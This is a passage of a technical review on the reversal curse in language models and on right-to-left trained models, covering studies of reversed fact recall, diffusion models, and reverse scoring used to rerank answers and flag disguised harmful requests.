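With this data, accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to nearly 50%, both for couples and for parents and children. The main obstacle was a shortcut the model can learn from sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which is to copy whatever name follows "wife of". It then answers that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names, and was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers but about 10% for names of three tokens. It ranged from 12%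 to 55% across the values tried for weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's weights small.

The method has little practical use, since anyone who can write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" for every couple could just as easily write "Bob's wife is Alice". It is of theoretical interest because it shows that ordinary next-token training can enable a model to recall a reversed fact without training it to predict Alice from Bob.

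### Order or meaning?

A model might fail on reversed questions because it hasn't learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". To separate this from the effect of order, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families, in which some people's relations appeared in only one direction.

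Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" tests whether the model understands the inverse relation, but the answer, B, still comes after A, as it did in training. The question "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation word as the training sentence, but the model has to recall A from B, against the training order. The best models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly, but accuracy was far lower on the second kind. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", where there is no inverse word to learn. This is good evidence that order causes the failure.

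As the researchers added more families to the training text, the models suddenly became able to apply inverse relations to new people described in the prompt, with accuracy rising from almost 0% to almost 100%. Over the same range, their accuracy on facts stored in their weights fell below 5%, probably because they had too many names to memorise.

When the training text stated each person's job both as "A's job is chef" and as "chef is the job of A", the models answered questions in both directions about equally well. In the third group of Berglund and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model saw only some facts in both orders and had to reverse the others.

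The study used template sentences and mostly single training runs. When Zhu and colleagues continued training a pretrained GPT-2 on the same kind of text, it also learned the inverse relations suddenly, but they didn't test whether it had the same trouble with reversed questions.

### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

Zhu and colleagues also trained a diffusion model on their data, and it answered questions about people's relations almost equally well in both directions. Diffusion models learn by filling in random blanks, so training on "Alice's child is Bob" sometimes requires the model to complete "□'s child is Bob". This teaches it to predict Alice from Bob, which left-to-right training on the same sentence does not.

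Jeon and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. The reversed question is "Bob's parent is □", where the blank comes after Bob instead of before. The training objective doesn't guarantee that training on one arrangement helps with the other.

Their answer concerns how a transformer stores and retrieves information. In a one-layer model, the contribution of Bob to the prediction "Alice" is

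α × Y(Alice, Bob)

where α is the attention that the blank pays to Bob and Y is the stored weight defined earlier. Rotary encodings influence only the attention. The stored weight is therefore the same whether Bob stands before or after the blank. Filling in "□'s child is Bob" strengthens Y(Alice, Bob), and "Bob's parent is □" can use it as long as the blank pays enough attention to Bob. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together, although the proof for rotary encodings rests on a statistical assumption that they describe as an idealisation.

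One experiment varied only the position encoding of a one-layer diffusion model trained in one order. On ten-token sequences, all versions got at least 98% right in the trained order. In the reversed order, accuracy was 11.5% with an older encoding that mixes the position into the stored content, 43.1% with rotary encodings, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a term for distance to the attention score. A left-to-right model of similar size scored 0%.

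They also fine-tuned five larger models on facts stated in one order and tested the models in both orders. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for T-REx, a set of facts that each link an entity to a description.

| Model | Trained parent to child, reversed | Trained child to parent, reversed | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 48.3 | 43.7 | 92.3 | 81.5 |
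| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 50.0 | 54.0 | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 6.9 | 87.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The diffusion models did much better on reversed questions, but they still lost accuracy on every test. Dream may have done worse on T-REx because it began as a left-to-right model. The theory explains why the stored link between the two names remains usable, but not how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child".

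### One fact or two?

When a model answers in both directions, it may have learned one fact or two separate ones. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, argue for the second possibility. They compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that reduce the curse. One is a model that fills in blanks and has no causal mask. The other keeps the left-to-right model and puts a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out in front of the complete sentence:

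□'s mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

When the model predicts "Tom Cruise" in the second sentence, it has already read the mother's name in the first. This trains a left-to-right model to predict A from B without reversing any text.

The table shows accuracy on reversed questions, in per cent. Models given ordinary training scored close to zero on all of them. For the last column, the researchers repeated the training but never blanked out the first item of a fact.

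| Test | Filling in blanks | Left to right with blanked copies | First item never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The last column shows that these methods work only if the model sometimes has to produce the first item. The identity bridge meets this condition because the model has to produce "Alice" at the end of "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", although it never has to produce her name from Bob's. The first two columns do not fairly compare the methods on the two language tests, because the blank-filling model there was BERT, with 340 million parameters, and the left-to-right model was Gemma 3, with 4 billion.

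Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity when recalling a fact and when recalling its reverse. The two patterns were far apart, whereas they should be alike if the models had stored a single fact. Using a linear probe, the researchers also found no consistent step from a fact to its reverse. They conclude that the models have stored two entries, and that the second doesn't follow from the first.

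The conclusion rests on little evidence. The distance measurements are averages across 20 facts, and the probes could not have detected a nonlinear link. The two analyses also disagree about which method groups facts more strongly by person. But the conclusion agrees with Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which the step from Alice to Bob uses Y(Bob, Alice) and the step back uses Y(Alice, Bob). In that theory, the two arrangements of a sentence share the entry for the same direction of recall.

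Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to the way transformers represent concepts. They conjecture that a model represents Tom Cruise inconsistently from one context to another, and that its representations of different concepts are entangled. They built a model based on JEPA, a design that learns to predict internal representations instead of words. It overcame the reversal curse without special training data or removing the causal mask, and adding memory layers that keep concepts apart improved it further. This suggests that left-to-right order alone doesn't make the curse inevitable, though this solution requires a different kind of model from those in general use.

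### Large models

The largest models are trained on so much text that it contains most well-known facts in both orders, which hides the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for it in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, all since superseded. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first tested whether a model had stored each one by giving it the original passage up to the missing word. They then asked about the fact in both directions. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the answer to the direct question is the club, and the answer to the reverse question is the band.

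GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without hidden reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts. A fact counted as recalled only if the model could answer both direct and reverse questions about it, so these models got most facts right in both directions. Berglund and colleagues, by contrast, found near-total failure with invented facts. This difference is what one would expect if the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stated many of the facts in both orders. Reverse questions were still harder for the models than direct ones.

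The gap between the two kinds of question disappeared when the models could choose from a list of answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the reversed facts but have trouble recalling them. The result is also compatible with the models storing facts in only one direction. If "Oasis" is on the list, a model can recall where Oasis first played and compare that with the club in the question, so it doesn't need to recall the band from the club.

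Hidden reasoning helps in a similar way. A model can think of candidate bands, recall the first gig of each, and pick the one that fits. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and that it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall facts in the opposite direction by reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on new facts, including Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to correct answers. For comparison, they trained another version on extra text generated from the facts, which restated some of them in reverse. The extra text helped only with the facts it covered and gave no benefit on a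 second dataset, while the trained reasoning carried over.

Reasoning worked best when the model could combine several stored facts to reach the answer. On pure reversals, where it can only guess a name and check it, the model did much better than chance but much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. Its weakness was in checking, as it often misjudged whether a guessed name matched the description.

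## Language models trained entirely from right to left

Adding reversed text to the training data can help a model recall facts in the opposite direction. Several teams have trained models only on reversed text. Such a model writes the last token first, so the beginning of its output can depend on the end. These models learn almost as well as ordinary left-to-right models, and have so far been used mainly to check answers that ordinary models wrote.

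### Turning the text around

To train a reverse model, developers tokenize the text as usual and then reverse the order of the tokens, so "The cat sat down" becomes "down sat cat The". The architecture stays the same, including the causal mask. The mask now hides the earlier words of the original sentence, so the model learns to predict "sat" from "down" and "cat" from "down sat". *BayesPrompt* (2026) points out that a reverse model is trained separately, not converted from a forward model, and learns its own attention patterns.

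The user gives a right-to-left model the end of a text, the model writes what comes before it, and a program flips the result into normal order. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave their model a sentence saying that this was why Mike had left his job to start a business. The model wrote the story leading up to it, from last sentence to first. In the story, Mike pays his way through college and takes a bank job he doesn't want to keep.

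### What the theory says about direction

By the chain rule, the lowest possible loss is the same in both directions. In *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) makes the stronger claim that for any network with parameters θ, there are parameters θ′ that give the reversed text the same loss. θ′ differs from θ only in how it numbers the vocabulary and, in some models, the positions. The theorem assumes that the tokenizer splits reversed text in the same places. Sahasrabudhe infers that matched forward and backward training runs should have indistinguishable learning curves.

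That inference is invalid because the proof reverses the causal mask along with the text. A network that reads "down sat cat The" from right to left starts with "The" and predicts "cat", as before, so its loss can't change. In practice, a right-to-left model keeps the ordinary mask and has to predict "sat" from "down". Renumbering the vocabulary can't turn one task into the other. The theorem shows that the loss function has no preferred direction, but not that both directions are equally easy to learn.

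Language itself does have a direction, since "The cat sat down" is far more common than "down sat cat The". Sahasrabudhe proposes measuring this with

A = limit of (1/n) × D(P ‖ P′) as n grows

where P is the distribution of texts of n tokens, P′ is the distribution of the same texts reversed, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A is zero if every text is as likely as its reversal. Sahasrabudhe argues that next-token training ignores this asymmetry and may therefore miss something that reasoning needs, but ran no experiments to test this.

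### Different orders, different probabilities

In 1951, Claude Shannon compared the two directions by having people guess the next or previous letter of a text. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, he noted that guessing backwards felt much harder but led to only slightly worse scores. In their own experiments, transformers trained backwards also did slightly worse. After training on about 27 billion tokens, a forward model with 405 million parameters had a loss of 2.88 per token on English text, compared with 2.902 for the backward model. In French the gap was larger, with losses of 2.788 and 2.862. The forward model had a lower loss in all eight languages, and the gap grew with model size and the amount of context.

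Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* that many such comparisons are flawed because the two models don't score exactly the same words. If the text has no special token to mark its start, a forward model never predicts "The" in "The cat sat down", while a backward model never predicts "down". Some studies had also trained a separate tokenizer on the reversed text, though Papadopoulos and colleagues had tried this and found that it made little difference.

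To avoid these problems, Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, all with a start token and the same tokenizer. They used three sizes, from 124 to 774 million parameters, and three token orders: forward, backward, and one fixed scrambled order. They trained each combination three times, starting from different random weights.

The perplexities of the forward and backward models on 9,413 test passages had a correlation above 0.99. The forward models were consistently slightly better, and the gap grew with model size. The scrambled models did far worse. Reversal keeps neighbouring words next to each other, while scrambling moves them apart. This matters because the forward and backward models attended most to nearby tokens and to those at the far end of the text, whereas the scrambled models spread their attention more evenly in the early and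 middle layers.

The small forward advantage therefore remained after the corrections. Luo and colleagues found no significant difference between forward and backward models on a test of neuroscience knowledge, in which a model must distinguish a study's real summary from an altered one.

### LEDOM and its forward counterparts

Yin and colleagues trained LEDOM in two sizes, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens, of which 284 billion were general text, 103 billion mathematics and 48 billion code. For comparison, they trained forward models with the same architecture, tokenizer and data. For the tests, they reversed the questions, worked examples and answers. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

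| Test | Forward, 2B | LEDOM, 2B | Forward, 7B | LEDOM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 37.8 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 23.0 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 57.4 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 62.4 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 40.2 | 19.8 | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 3.0 | 1.7 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
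| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 8.5 | 2.4 | 13.4 | 1.2 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that LEDOM can compete on tests of meaning. It beat its forward counterpart only on OpenBookQA and BoolQ, and only at the smaller size. Neither result is much evidence for their conclusion. OpenBookQA has four options per question, and both models scored about as well as random guessing. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have matched or beaten both. The larger LEDOM scored 37.8% on BoolQ, almost exactly what it would have scored by always answering "no". HellaSwag is better evidence, since LEDOM scored well above the 25% expected from guessing and fairly close to the forward model.

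LEDOM also learned more slowly and ended with a higher training loss, which must be because right-to-left predictions are harder for a network to learn. Yin and colleagues instead attribute this to the words before a token revealing more about it, on average, than the words after it. That can't be right as stated, because the chain rule makes the two averages equal over a whole text.

The claim that LEDOM overcomes the reversal curse rests on one published example. Given the ending "is the author of Harry Potter", LEDOM supplied "J.K. Rowling". But training from right to left on a sentence such as "J.K. Rowling is the author of Harry Potter" already teaches it to predict the name from the description. A real test would give it only the name and ask for the description, using invented facts that its training text always states with the name first. LEDOM should fail that test, by the earlier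 argument about one-way training. Yin and colleagues changed "natural resolution" of the curse to "structural handling" in the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

### Checking a forward model's answers

A reverse model can measure how well an answer accounts for the question. Let x be the question and y a candidate answer. A forward model estimates p(y | x), and a reverse model estimates p(x | y). Bayes' rule connects the two:

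p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

For a question x and an answer y, p(x | y) equals p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y). When a program compares several answers to the same question, p(x) stays the same but p(y), the probability of the answer without any question, varies. Dividing by p(y) penalises answers that would fit almost any question.

For example, the question "Why do cats purr?" could have two candidate answers, "There can be many reasons for that" and "Cats purr when they are content, and sometimes to calm themselves". The following probabilities are made up, with p(x) = 0.001.

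| Answer | p(y given x) | p(y) | p(x given y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many reasons | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Content or calming themselves | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The forward model scores the vague answer higher by two to one, but the reverse model scores the specific answer higher by fifty to one, because few questions that aren't about purring would lead to it.

A perfect forward model would not need this help, since it could estimate p(y) by scoring the answer without the question. Real models make mistakes, though, and a forward and a reverse model may make different ones. A forward model can also score the question given the answer if a prompt shows it the answer and asks for the question.

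*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) tested these possibilities separately. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 16 responses to each of 805 questions, and different models were then used to pick the best one. GPT-4 compared each chosen response with one it had written itself. The table shows the chosen responses' win rates in per cent, corrected for GPT-4's preference for long answers.

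| How the response was chosen | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single response, no choice | 24.4 |
| Separate forward model scores the answer given the question | 24.3 |
| Gemini scores its own answers given the question | 27.1 |
| Forward model scores the question given the answer | 29.2 |
| Reverse model scores the question given the answer | 32.4 |

Scoring the question instead of the answer added 4.9 points with the same kind of forward model, and training in reverse added another 3.2. Without the correction for length, reverse training added only about 1.7 points. Each score had a standard error of about 1.25 points.

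The direction of scoring mattered even more in finding the sentence in a news article that supports a summary. Forward and reverse models both did badly when scoring the article sentence given the summary, with similarity scores of 9.3 and 7.6. When scoring the summary given the article sentence, the forward model reached 45.0 and the reverse model 53.2. For retrieving medical documents, the forward model prompted to score in the opposite direction did better than the reverse model, at 48.1 against 43.2 on a standard ranking measure. Scoring the documents given the query gave only 3.9. Much of the benefit therefore comes from scoring the same short text for every candidate, which reduces the effect of the candidates' wording, and a forward model can do that too.

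Yerram and colleagues also used reverse models to catch harmful requests that a safety filter had missed. The reverse model reads the response and writes questions that could have led to it, and the filter then checks those questions. This may expose a disguised request, because the generated questions may ask for the same thing plainly. At one setting, the method caught 8 of 11 harmful questions that the filter had let through and about a third of a larger set of deliberate attacks. It wrongly blocked at most 2% of harmless questions.

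Yin and colleagues combine the two directions into a single score for mathematical answers:

score = p(y | x)^(1 − λ) × p(x | y)^λ

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the reverse model. With λ = 0.5, the vague answer about purring scores about 0.006 and the specific one about 0.032. They fine-tuned LEDOM on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and used it to choose among 64 answers from each of three forward models. On MATH-500, QwenMath scored 78.0% when it always wrote its most likely next token, 73.9% when a program picked one of the 64 answers at random, and 80.8% with the combined score. DeepSeekMath's score on a smaller competition rose from 12.5% to 27.5%.

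Some of these tests are very small. The largest gain on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, was from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems solved. Yin and colleagues did not compare the method with a trained checking model or with simply taking the most common of the 64 answers. Their proof that the combined score penalises invented reasoning assumes that such reasoning gets a lower reverse score, which is the point in question. They support that assumption with a handful of examples, including an answer that didn't account for a download having to start again.

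### Scoring multiple-choice questions in reverse

*Reversal Blessing* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions. The forward models chose the option with the highest length-adjusted probability given the question, while the reverse models chose the option that made the question most probable. The study trained matched pairs with 2 and 8 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. The reverse models had a training loss 2.1% to 2.4% higher. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the larger pair on eight of the eleven tests.

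| Test | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 25.0 | 31.7 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 45.0 | 48.4 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 38.9 | 37.1 |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 77.8 | 59.1 |
| School science (ARC) | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 71.6 | 49.2 |

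The reverse models did better than the forward models on the first four tests at both sizes, and also when Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller pair on a different collection of text. They did worse on the other seven, in some cases by a wide margin.

One explanation for the wins is that forward scoring compares options with different wording. If "dog" and "puppy" are both reasonable wordings of the right answer, they split the probability between them, and a wrong option can score higher than either. In reverse scoring, the model predicts the same question from every option. Reverse scoring also divides by p(y), which may explain the large gain on TruthfulQA. A popular misconception has a high p(y) because people often repeat it.

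Zhang and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the better direction is the one with less uncertainty, measured as conditional entropy. Their estimates broadly support this but rest on a single sample per question. The two exceptions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, account for half of the reverse models' wins. The study also compared reverse scoring with only one kind of forward scoring. A forward model could make a similar correction by dividing p(y | x) by p(y), so some of the wins may not come from reverse training.

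### The same limit in mirror image

A reverse model can't read the tokens that come earlier in the text, just as a forward model can't read the later ones. The invoice template in the section on answers before reasoning puts the total first, which would suit a reverse model because it would write 78, then 98, and then the total of 176. Ordinary worked solutions end with the total, so a reverse model would have to write 176 before the steps that lead to it.

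One of LEDOM's answers shows the effect. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns 9 × $2 = $18 a day. LEDOM first wrote that she makes $16, then that 8 × 2 = 16, and then a calculation to justify the $2 price. The 8 eggs have no basis in the problem, but they make the product 16. LEDOM's poor programming score has a similar cause, because it has to use variables and functions before it defines them.

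Zhang and colleagues trained forward and reverse 2-billion-parameter models from scratch on nearly all 100 million products of two numbers with up to four digits, then had them pick the correct equation from four options. When the product came last, as in 1958 × 82 = 160556, the forward model was right 99.8% of the time and the reverse model 59.7%, because the reverse model had to work from the product back to the factors. When the training equations put the product first, the reverse model scored 100%. The forward model still scored 97.8%, perhaps because the wrong options were easier to reject in that format.

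### Asking an ordinary model to write backwards

Ordinary models see almost no reversed text in training. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) fed reversed text to Llama 2 and found a very high loss, which fell quickly with further training but stayed above the loss on normal text. When they started from random weights and trained on text in both directions, the two losses were almost identical. This also held for German, Korean and Arabic. The result is compatible with the forward advantage that other teams measured, since a gap of 1% or 2% would hardly show on a loss curve. Yu, Xu and colleagues tested how well the models predicted text but did not test the quality of the text they wrote.

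Some texts, especially coherent articles, were easier to predict backwards, while repetitive advertisements and manual pages were easier to predict forwards. Yu and colleagues used this difference to select training data. They chose the one billion tokens, out of six billion, with the largest advantage for the reverse direction and trained Llama 2 on them. Its MMLU score rose from 45.3% to 46.2%, whereas training on a random billion tokens lowered it to 43.6%.

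Models can be trained in both directions with little loss of performance. In a small experiment, snimu (*fw bw prediciton*, 2025) added a backward prediction to 5% of a model's training steps, with a special token to mark the direction. The models learned the backward task almost perfectly. Smaller models became slightly worse at normal text, but the largest did not. Without the extra steps, loss on the backward task rose during training, so practice in one direction made the models worse at the other. Yerram and colleagues' model trained in both orders chose responses nearly as well as their purely reverse one, at 31.2% against 32.4%.

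An ordinary model is therefore likely to draft poorly in reverse if it is only prompted to do so. It can learn to reverse a few digits from a few thousand examples, but a reversed paragraph or a long line of reversed q is unlike almost anything in its training data. Fine-tuning can fix much of this, as it did for the song translator that read English forwards and wrote Chinese backwards. Even a model that already handles text in both directions would need training on this mix of a forward question and a reversed answer, because in a fully reversed document the question is backwards too.
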